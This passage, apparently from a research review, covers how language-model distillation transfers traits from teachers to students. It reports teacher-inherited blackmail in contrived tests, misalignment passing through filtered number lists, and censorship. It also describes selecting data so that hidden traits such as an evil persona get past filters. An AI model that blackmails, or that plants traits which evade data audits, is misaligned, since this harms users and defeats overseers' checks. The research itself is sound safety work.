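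Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They replaced each MLP in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its counterpart from the base model and trained a sparse network alongside it to supply the difference. The features therefore describe only what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs. By an AI judge's estimate, about 48% of the 229,000 features concerned general language, 37% technical subjects and only 9% reasoning habits.

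Hesitation depended on just 5,623 of these features. Most of them promote words such as "wait", and the rest activate on formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing them reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses, while accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks. When Hu and colleagues put the base model's MLPs into the student and added only these features, the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length returned.

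They also traced a single "Wait" that the student was about to write just after correctly solving a competition problem. The new features that contributed to it took their input mainly from the base model's representations, and none of them checked the answer. The base model's own MLPs might still do some checking, and the method doesn't explain changes in the attention heads.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give distillation a larger role. They sorted the sentences in a model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as verifying a result, and trained a steering vector to produce each kind in the base model. Whenever the base model and the reasoning model predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. If the steered base model does as well as the reasoning model,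 it presumably already had the necessary mechanisms and lacked only the ability to use them at the right time.

On three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained by reinforcement learning alone. For the four students distilled from R1's text, the average of the published results is only 8.5%. (Venhoff and colleagues give 11%, which seems to include QwQ-32B, a model trained by both methods.) The cleanest comparison is between two reasoning models that both started as Qwen2.5-32B and perform almost equally well:

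| Reasoning model | Benchmark | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| R1-Distill (text distillation) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill (text distillation) | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

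Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its existing mechanisms, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead have failed to capture what the distilled students learned.

This can be reconciled with the other findings. Ward and colleagues' vector caused backtracking in the student but not in the base model, so the student had gained a new response to a representation the base model already had. Steering the base model can't reproduce a response it lacks, and for the same pair of Llama models, Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered none of the gap on average. Hu and colleagues' hesitation features also fit this account, since they are new but read from existing representations in the base model.

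### Does the change depend on the teacher?

None of these four studies examined R1's activations. Any text full of checks and second thoughts might have caused much the same changes, no matter which model wrote it. Testing this requires comparing students trained on text from different teachers.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, did this by blending two models with the same architecture, a reasoning model with weights θ_R and a short-answer model with weights θ_I:

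$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R+\lambda\,\theta_I$$

As λ rises, the teacher's solutions get shorter, and over a narrow range it stops writing a separate reasoning passage. Kim and colleagues made three series of such teachers. They trained three small students from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on each, using only mathematics problems that every teacher in the series had solved. The students trained with LoRA at rank 16, which limits each update to a weight matrix to 16 directions. This let the researchers measure how far the directions from different teachers overlap.

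In each series, the directions changed most around the point where the teacher stopped reasoning. Before that point, students of different teachers shared about 5 to 8 of the 16 directions. Removing the shared directions reduced reflective words such as "wait" from 22.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 words, averaged over all nine combinations of series and student. Removing other directions had much less effect, although in one series, removing random directions from within the update worked almost as well when they made up the same share of the update.

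Solutions also shorten most at the point where reasoning stops, so the shared directions might have more to do with length. Only one series helps separate the effects of length and reasoning. In its first step, the training solutions halved in length but the teacher kept its reasoning format, and students kept 55% of the shared directions. In the next step, solutions shortened by a similar factor and the format disappeared, and students kept only 17%. The number of reflective words had already fallen by a factor of three in the first step, so the directions may have more to do with the format than with hesitation.

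These students mostly learned a style. Training on the full reasoning model's text lowered their average accuracy on MATH-500 from 26.9% to 13.9%. Removing the shared directions brought it back up to 24.7%. The students had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may gain more from the same text.

The experiment shows that the student's internal changes depend on how the teacher writes. It doesn't show that the student's directions correspond to anything in the teacher, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare the students' activations with the teachers'. If reasoning also depends on a few directions in the teacher, researchers could use the blended teachers to check whether those directions lose their effect at the same λ.

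### Gemini 3 Flash with four sets of answers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team varied the teacher on a larger scale in an informal research update in 2026. The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour. It studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after its usual fine-tuning:

- Negative emotion, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 10 while a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.
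- Date confusion, the share of answers in which the model doubts that it is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Blackmail, the share of runs in which the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows very little of these traits. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to those prompts. One set was the original Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

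Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the answers. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers and disappeared with the Olmo set, and the students of Kimi and GLM also moved towards their own teachers' scores. But the students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

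The team then mixed the Gemini and Olmo answers. When it chose prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while fewer Gemini answers were enough to produce blackmail. When it chose specific groups of prompts, the 734 where either model's answer mentioned a date were important for date confusion, and the 540 where either answer involved role-play were important for blackmail.

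Using Gemini's answers for one of these groups of prompts, and Olmo's for everything else, was enough to produce the corresponding trait. Starting from all of Gemini's answers and replacing those for that group, 5% to 7% of the total, with Olmo's removed the trait. Deleting the group instead, and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest, left the trait almost unchanged.

A likely reason is that deleting the 734 prompts still leaves a student with 9,266 Gemini answers and no examples of another way to treat dates, so it may extend Gemini's general manner to them. Replacement gives the student examples of different behaviour in those cases.

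The team considered seven explanations for why filtering fails:

- The remaining answers contain mild versions of the trait that the filter misses.
- The trait passes through subliminal learning, which normally needs teacher and student to share starting weights.
- The student recognises itself as Gemini and adopts a Gemini character that it learned about in pretraining.
- The student infers from the answers what kind of assistant would write them, and that assistant also has the trait.
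- The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them.
- Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would change it.

Changing only the answers removed date confusion and blackmail, which is strong evidence against the last three explanations for those two traits. The team also counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations. The students of Kimi and GLM are stronger evidence against it, since other companies developed those teachers. A single Gemini character is also an unlikely explanation, because the three traits behaved differently.

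The main remaining explanations are mild examples and an inferred character, and the experiment can't separate them. The team suspects that blackmail comes from Gemini's readiness to play roles, which many kinds of answer could convey. Training on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each refused by at least one of the models, was enough to raise the blackmail rate. However, Olmo 3 rarely recognises the opportunity for blackmail, so its low rate may reflect limited ability more than better conduct.

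All these results are about behaviour, and the team measured nothing inside the models. A student's date confusion might come from the same kind of representation as Gemini 3.1 Pro's or from a different one, and its answers would not show which.

A smaller replication with open models found a similar pattern across developers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already had some fine-tuning, blackmailed in about 5% of runs before it was trained on answers from Google's Gemma 4 and in 25.8% afterward. Removing 844 role-play prompts from the 20,000 in the training data left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma 4's answers to those 844 prompts with answers from a Qwen model that seldom blackmails reduced it to 8.7%. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma 4's answers almost never blackmailed, so a teacher's trait doesn't transfer to every student.

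In this replication, unlike in the Gemini experiment, negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model. Gemma 3 27B shows the trait unusually strongly, which might explain the difference. The student picked up the trait even after a filter removed every answer with any visible negative emotion, though its outbursts were mostly mild. Removing all answers that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma but left it just as negative, which counts against the idea that it was playing a character it knew by name.

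The replication also tested censorship. A Qwen 3.5 model denied about 44% of documented facts on topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. Llama-3.2-3B denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterwards, even though the four answers (out of 20,000) that a filter flagged as related to China had been removed. Adding 660 prompts on these topics with answers from an honest model reduced the rate to about 5%. Llama may have learned the trait from the remaining answers about politics in general, so this isn't clear evidence of transfer through unrelated text.

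### When the teacher only scores the student's text

A shared origin still matters in on-policy distillation, the method in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the teacher scores text the student wrote. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared teachers from the same base model as the student (same-origin) with teachers from a different one (cross-origin).

Training on problems the teacher never solved helped students as much as training on problems it always solved, so students seem to learn a way of working more than particular answers. With a same-origin teacher, students trained only on English mathematics problems approached the teacher's level in Chinese, on longer problems and in programming. Students with cross-origin teachers improved mostly on the kind of problem in the training data, even when those teachers were stronger models.

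Li and colleagues also trained a student with a cross-origin teacher for mathematics and a same-origin teacher for science and instruction following. Increasing the share of mathematics prompts made the student worse at mathematics. The same-origin teacher was also good at mathematics, and the student apparently learned more mathematics from that teacher's scores on other subjects than from the cross-origin teacher.

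The researchers compared each student's 16 most likely next tokens with its teacher's. The overlap started higher for same-origin pairs and rose during training, whereas for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. This measures outputs, so it doesn't show whether same-origin students also became more like their teachers internally. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the higher initial overlap from the effect of the shared weights behind it.

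Internal measurements suggest that there may be little room for change in the student. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained students with two kinds of teacher. When the teacher was the student itself after further reinforcement learning, the distillation loss fell by 96.2% on average, and students closed 71% to 77% of the accuracy gap. With larger teachers, the loss fell by only 25.1%, and students closed 13% to 48% of the gap. In both cases, the student's weights changed by less than 0.1%, and its representations stayed close to their starting state, with CKA above 0.98 in every layer.

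CKA therefore didn't distinguish students that learned most of what the teacher could do from students that learned little. It would be equally uninformative about inheritance between related models. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), the student's mean CKA with three teachers from its own family was already 0.987 to 0.992 over the first 25 of 28 layers before any distillation.

### Students pretrained on teacher-written text

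All the students so far had finished pretraining before they were trained on the teacher's text, so they could build on representations they already had. A student that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its training text. If text alone can transmit a mechanism, the effect should be easiest to find in models pretrained largely or entirely on machine-written corpora, like the one in *It's All Training*. But resemblance between such a student and its teacher would be hard to interpret, because much of the teacher's text rephrases human documents and the teacher also learned from human text.

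*RAPID* (2026) offers weak evidence that exposure to a teacher during pretraining doesn't guarantee similar representations later. Google pretrained the whole Gemma 3 family with distillation, yet the Gemma 3 students in this study resembled their teachers less than the Qwen 2.5 students did. However, all these students had also trained to match their teachers' activations directly, and the families differ in many other ways. The comparison also used only 500 mathematics problems, which is few for models of this width.

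A decisive experiment would need two teachers, A and B, that perform a task equally well with different circuits. Each would rewrite the same collection of human documents. Researchers would then train several students from random weights on each version, with the same architecture, vocabulary and amount of text, and train others on the original documents. If *s* is a measure of similarity between a student *S* and a teacher *T*, the quantity of interest is

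$$I=\big[s(S_A,T_A)-s(S_A,T_B)\big]-\big[s(S_B,T_A)-s(S_B,T_B)\big]$$

Suppose A's students score 0.62 with teacher A and 0.58 with teacher B, while B's students score 0.60 and 0.59. Both groups are closer to A, perhaps because A's circuit is easier to learn, but the gap is 0.04 for A's students and 0.01 for B's. The difference between these gaps, *I* = 0.03, depends on which teacher wrote the text. It would count as evidence of inheritance if it exceeded the variation between students with different random weights.

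The similarity measure should include ablation and patching as well as CKA. The students trained on human documents would show how much resemblance arises without machine-written text. They might even be more like the teachers than the other students are, because they learn from the kind of text the teachers learned from. Another group could train on the teachers' full probabilities, to test whether these can transmit mechanisms that text does not.

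## How can unrelated-looking data carry a teacher's trait?

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that shows no visible trace of it, whereas the text that passed on Gemini's or Qwen's habits showed at least traces of them. For example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists comes to prefer owls too. This happens mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. A theorem explains why the shared start matters, but it gives little information about how much of the trait transfers, and researchers still disagree about what in the numbers carries it.

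### Owls, numbers and the filter

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In the main experiment, they created a teacher by using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and kept only the completions that followed a strict format of numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those completions, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

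In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, the researchers compared this student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers the same model generated without a system prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

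Misalignment also passed through numbers. In this experiment, fine-tuning had made the teacher broadly misaligned, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In other versions, the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

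To check whether the filter had missed something, Cloud and colleagues prompted language models to classify the data by trait, showed a model examples of the data in its prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. A list like "285, 574, 384" has no meaning that a classifier could use to detect the trait. Any difference between an owl-loving teacher's numbers and ordinary ones is a slight statistical shift, and measuring it would require thousands of lists and a neutral baseline. Putting examples in a prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the theorem below depends entirely on changes to the weights.

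Recovering the trait is possible, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written prompt reflecting the trait hidden in a dataset. In one prompt it recovered, the model's "sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others."

The strongest evidence against a hidden meaning in the numbers comes from changing the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also generally failed between different GPT models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think were trained from the same checkpoint. If the numbers meant "owl" in a way any capable model could learn, the other students should have picked up the trait too.

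### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts with the same initial weights as its teacher did, one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs can't, to first order, move the student away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026) give the core of the argument in a few lines in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. (The Jacobian in the earlier discussion of Jacobian matching was with respect to the inputs.) If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. With a squared-error loss, a step of size η then changes the student's weights by

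$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step is at right angles to the teacher's displacement only if that displacement doesn't change the outputs the student sees. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the version for probabilities, where a matrix *H* sits between *J*ᵀ and *J*. Because *H* has no negative eigenvalues, the sign of the result stays the same. Text distillation gives the same step on average.

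The connection to the trait comes from how the teacher learned it. Suppose the teacher took one small gradient step on some loss *L*, so that Δ = −ε∇*L*. The student's step changes that same loss by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\Delta\cdot\delta}{\varepsilon}\le 0$$

The student therefore gets better at whatever the teacher trained on, or at least no worse, without seeing any of the teacher's training data.

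The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters. The difference between their outputs then includes every disagreement between the two starting models, and the student's derivatives no longer match the teacher's. As a result, Δ · δ could have either sign.

The guarantee covers only the direction of the student's update. For example, a network might have two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at zero, and a single output, *a* + 2*b*. If the teacher has learned *a* = 1 and *b* is still zero, its output is 1. One gradient step with η = 0.2 takes the student to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, which also gives an output of 1. The student now matches the teacher on this input, but if the trait depends on *a* alone, the student has acquired only a fifth of it. As with Ojha and colleagues' linear classifiers, training on more varied inputs would bring the student's weights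 closer to the teacher's.

Zhang and Chen found a case in which the outputs the student trains on barely reflect the relevant change. They trained small networks on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned to match only its digit outputs, on images of digits. In a network with four hidden units, students made the clothing error 41% as often as their teachers. In small convolutional networks, students almost never made it. For the trait to transfer, the relevant part of Δ must affect the outputs the student trains on, even when the student and teacher share starting weights.

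### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested a small image classifier to show that the effect isn't limited to language models. The network has the usual ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, with no loss applied to its auxiliary outputs, but these still change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains only to match the auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. It trains without digit images and, unlike Hinton and colleagues' student, without the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classifies digits far better than chance.

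Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer and tested which parts are necessary.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Teacher's starting weights | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Teacher's starting weights, only the auxiliary output layer trains | 8.37% |
| Teacher's starting weights, only the hidden layer trains | 73.11% |

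Their analysis shows how training on one set of outputs improves another. Let *A* be the derivatives of the digit outputs on a real image and *B* those of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image, both with respect to the weights. If the teacher took one step on the real image, whose loss has gradient *g* with respect to the digit outputs, then the student's step on the noise image changes its digit outputs by

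$$-\eta\varepsilon\,MM^{\top}g,\qquad M=AB^{\top}$$

A matrix of the form *MM*ᵀ never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees, so to first order the change can't increase the loss. *M* is zero unless the two sets of outputs share some weights. The digit and auxiliary outputs share only the hidden layer, so freezing that layer stops the transfer.

The student's digit output layer never trains, so it keeps its random starting weights. The hidden layer must therefore have moved towards features that this layer can use to classify digits. The teacher's hidden layer had learned to work with an output layer that started from the same weights. A student with different starting weights has a different output layer, so even a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden features would probably not help it much. The shared starting weights that seem necessary for learning may be necessary partly for turning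 what the student has learned into correct digit predictions.

The theorem applies to any inputs, but some may transfer the trait better than others because ‖*J*Δ‖ depends on the input. Li and colleagues found that noise transferred more than real images of digits. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that loved cats. Its students chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number sequences, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% without a biased teacher. Li and colleagues argue that random inputs engage more of the network. But medical questions also constrain the answers more than requests for numbers do, so the teacher's bias may simply have had less room to affect them.

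### From one step to thousands

In practice, students take many steps, and teachers end up some distance from where they started. After the first step, the student is no longer at θ₀, so the theorem no longer applies.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. They ran the digit experiment 100 times with three auxiliary outputs, and students reached an average accuracy of 55.28%, with single runs between 26% and 76%. At each step they compared the gradient of the distillation loss with the gradient of the loss on real digits. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, which means they were 89.6 degrees apart. (Two random directions in a network of this size, about 270,000 weights, would typically have a cosine within 0.002 of zero.)

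To find out whether so slight an agreement matters, they removed it. Whenever the distillation gradient *d* pointed partly along the digit gradient *t*, they replaced it with

$$\tilde d=d-\frac{d\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

Accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance, while the students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. So a student can fit its teacher's outputs equally well with or without the trait. The drop in accuracy is also good evidence that the first-order effect drives the transfer in this network. The drop was partly guaranteed, because the intervention deletes the component that improves digit classification, but the students could still have improved through higher-order effects, and they didn't.

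Li and colleagues offer a theory of the later steps. They split each update into three parts: one that still has the form *MM*ᵀ, one caused by drift in the derivatives, and one caused by the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the first part accumulates over time while the other two average to zero, but they assume this averaging without proving it. Their measurements fit the theory. The updates pointed noisily but persistently towards better digit classification, and hardly at all when the starting weights differed.

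How far the teacher moves from the shared start also matters. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate and found that as the teacher moved further, students first improved, because the signal grew stronger, and then got worse. Once Δ is large, the linear approximation fails and many different weight changes can reproduce the same outputs. Where the approximation holds, it predicts more than the sign. Before any training, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first step and Δ, and this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the accuracy students later reached.

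Nobody has run an equally direct test in a language model, and the closest evidence concerns when the trait is acquired. In *Liminal Training*, Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues (2025) found that small Qwen models acquired the trait in a sharp spike within the first 10 to 20 training steps, while the student is still close to the shared starting point. They proposed keeping the student's outputs near the original model's during that period. When Kitkana and Arora tried this on digits, it weakened the early alignment but only delayed the transfer, and students still reached 48.97%.

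### Entangled tokens

The theorem treats the teacher's outputs as a whole, so it doesn't identify which numbers carry the preference for owls. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that specific ones do. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the unembeddings of unrelated tokens can't all be perpendicular. If the final vector *f*(*x*) moves by a small amount *c* along *g*(owl), the logit of the token "087" changes by

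$$c\;g(\text{owl})\cdot g(\text{087})$$

When this product is positive, making "owl" more likely also makes "087" slightly more likely. Zur and colleagues call the two tokens entangled. On their account, a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would. The student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by prompting the model instead of fine-tuning it. When the system prompt said that the model loved the number 23, the probability that it preferred cats rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals and subliminal learning for 7, and the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same animals. They also found that most animals' entangled numbers were unusually common in data from the teacher that preferred that animal. With enough data, counting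 the numbers can therefore sometimes reveal which animal the teacher preferred.

Entanglement explains how a list of numbers can carry a preference for an animal, and Madl found causal evidence for it in a related setting. Students were trained on a teacher's outputs with the trait's own token masked out of the loss, and the preference still transferred through tokens with similar unembeddings. Editing the trait token's unembedding to be perpendicular to theirs stopped the transfer, while random edits of the same size did not. Number lists differ from this setting because they contain no words that resemble "owl", whereas Madl's students could learn from the trait token's close neighbours in the vocabulary.

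For number sequences, several results count against entangled tokens as the main carrier:

- If the frequency of certain numbers carried the trait, their order wouldn't matter. Yet shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes from Cloud and colleagues' experiments.
- Entangled numbers mostly have low probabilities. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28% but didn't disappear.
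- In Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its single most likely token, which excludes rare numbers entirely. (For eagles, more random sampling worked better.)
- In *Was it owl a dream*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the animal's logit rose from layer to layer while the logits of its supposedly entangled numbers stayed constant.

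The prompting evidence is also narrower than it first looked. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the similarity between an animal's and a number's unembeddings predicts the effect of prompting with that number. The average correlation was 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the 70B version. In two Qwen3 models, which split numbers into several tokens, the association between numbers and animals was slightly negative when Velmurugan scored all the digits in sequence. These tests prompted models without changing their weights, so they limit the account but don't show what happens during fine-tuning.

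### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, look for the signal at particular positions in the text instead of in particular numbers. At most positions, a teacher that loves owls and a teacher that loves cats would write the same next token. Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens at the few positions where the teachers would differ "divergence tokens". When they left these tokens out of the student's loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that in Schrodi and colleagues' work the trait still transferred when students trained only on tokens that weren't entangled.

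Such positions are rare. In *Imprinting* (2026), divergent tokens made up about 2% of ordinary answers from two Qwen3-32B teachers, one trained to accept harm and one to avoid it. The two teachers diverged on different words, which weren't about safety. For the harm-avoiding teacher, they were disproportionately function words.

This account explains the results that entanglement has difficulty explaining. Whether a token is divergent depends on what comes before it, so shuffling the numbers should destroy the signal. The account also explains how a trait can transfer from a teacher that always writes its most likely token. Suppose the owl-loving teacher gives the next digit a 52% chance of being 7 and a 48% chance of being 4, and the cat-loving teacher does the reverse. If each always writes the more likely digit, the owl-loving teacher will write only 7s there and the cat-loving teacher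 only 4s, even though their probabilities for each digit differ by just four percentage points.

The definition of a divergence token makes the masking result less surprising, however. With that kind of sampling, a token that isn't divergent is one that the other teachers would also have written after the same text. Removing the divergence tokens from the loss therefore removes nearly everything that distinguishes the student's teacher from the others. The experiment locates the signal convincingly but doesn't explain why learning to write 7 in a certain place makes a model like owls. A student with different starting weights doesn't acquire the preference when trained on the same divergence tokens, so the rest of the explanation has to come from the starting weights.

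Schrodi and colleagues also find that early layers are critical, and that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough for the trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests that the way a bias shifts the numbers is essentially arbitrary, like the behaviour of a random network, and that training on those numbers produces the same bias only in a student with the same network. Blank and colleagues propose a more specific link, a single direction in activation space that the teacher's system prompt produces and the student learns.

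### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, don't single out any tokens. They start from an empirical regularity in language models, which they call log-linearity. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and a response *r*, the log-probability is approximately a dot product:

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle$$

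Here ψ turns each training example into a vector and φ does the same for each system prompt, in roughly 10,000 dimensions. An example's score for a behaviour is how much more likely the response becomes when the system prompt asks for that behaviour:

$$\log\Pr[r\mid s,p]-\log\Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\rangle$$

An unrelated example's score is close to zero but rarely exactly zero. Suppose 10,000 examples are unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions, each with a component of 0.01 along the behaviour's direction and otherwise random. Their sum has a component of 100 along that direction and about 1 along any other given direction, so the dataset points towards the behaviour even though no single example shows it.

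This suggests a way to create hidden effects on purpose. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing dataset of preference pairs, each a prompt with a better and a worse response, and scored every pair by how much a system prompt favoured the better response over the worse one. They trained students on only the highest-scoring pairs. When the system prompt used for scoring asked for Spanish, the students began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. An evil persona and preferences for animals transferred in the same way.

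The original number experiments are consistent with this account. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that responses written by a biased teacher have, on average, a higher log-probability under that teacher than under a neutral one, and that the difference equals the KL divergence between the two. A biased teacher therefore produces examples whose scores are positive on average, without the selection needed to find such examples in existing data. Log-linearity is also compatible with divergence tokens, because a response's score is a sum over its tokens, and a few tokens could account for most of that sum.

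The effects of selected preference data carry over to students from other model families, but the effects of teacher-written numbers generally don't, and this account doesn't explain the difference. In a talk, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026), Shetty explains that the low-dimensional structure appears during pretraining and that its linear relationships are consistent across models, even for nonsensical text. If so, it isn't obvious why a list of numbers should pass on a trait only to a student that shares the teacher's starting point. The effects of numbers might depend on parts of ψ that are peculiar to each model, while those of ordinary sentences depend mostly on parts that models share, but the theory doesn't predict this. The theory also describes only inputs and outputs, so it isn't enough to determine whether the student produces the behaviour in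 the same way as the teacher.

### Faithful paraphrases

The number experiments don't show whether text with a fixed meaning can carry a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Teachers with a particular favorite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word associated with the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases. For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also ran a version where the sentences insulted the teacher's favorite animal.

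The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose the animal than control students, whose teacher had no preference.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences that insult the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

A student model trained on thousands of statements about how vicious dolphins are comes to like dolphins more if a teacher that loves dolphins paraphrased the statements. The mention of dolphins doesn't explain this, because paraphrases of the same statements by a neutral teacher had no significant effect. It is also unlikely that the teacher caused the effect by softening the insults. Another model rechecked the paraphrases, and manual inspection of those it rejected found that the teacher had weakened or reversed the meaning in at most 0.3%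 of accepted samples.

The result is compatible with Schrodi and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing usually suppresses subliminal learning. They reworded the prompts, so the student trained in a different context from the one in which the teacher had written its answers. Here the teacher did the paraphrasing, and its choice of words was the signal.

Divergence tokens are a natural candidate for that signal, since two equally faithful paraphrases of a sentence can use different words at many points, but Gisler and colleagues didn't test for them. We also don't know why the preference for owls rose 48 points over the untrained model when Cloud and colleagues used numbers, but barely rose with paraphrases. The animal, the starting model and the teacher's prompt were essentially the same in both experiments, so whether a trait transfers must also depend on the kind of text the student is trained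 on.

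## Is the trait stored in the student as it was in the teacher?

When a student acquires a preference from unrelated data, at least part of that preference is a shift of the activations in a particular direction, as it is in the teacher. The evidence is clearest when researchers create the teacher's preference by adding a known vector to its activations. When they use a system prompt instead, two teams have found the teacher's direction in the student, but two others have failed to recover a working direction from the teacher's data.

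### The teacher's vector and the student's

Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector. If the prompt shifts the model's activations in about the same way whatever the user asks, then adding the average shift directly should have a similar effect. A student could acquire the preference by learning to add that shift itself. They defined one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

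$$v_T=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],\qquad v_S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

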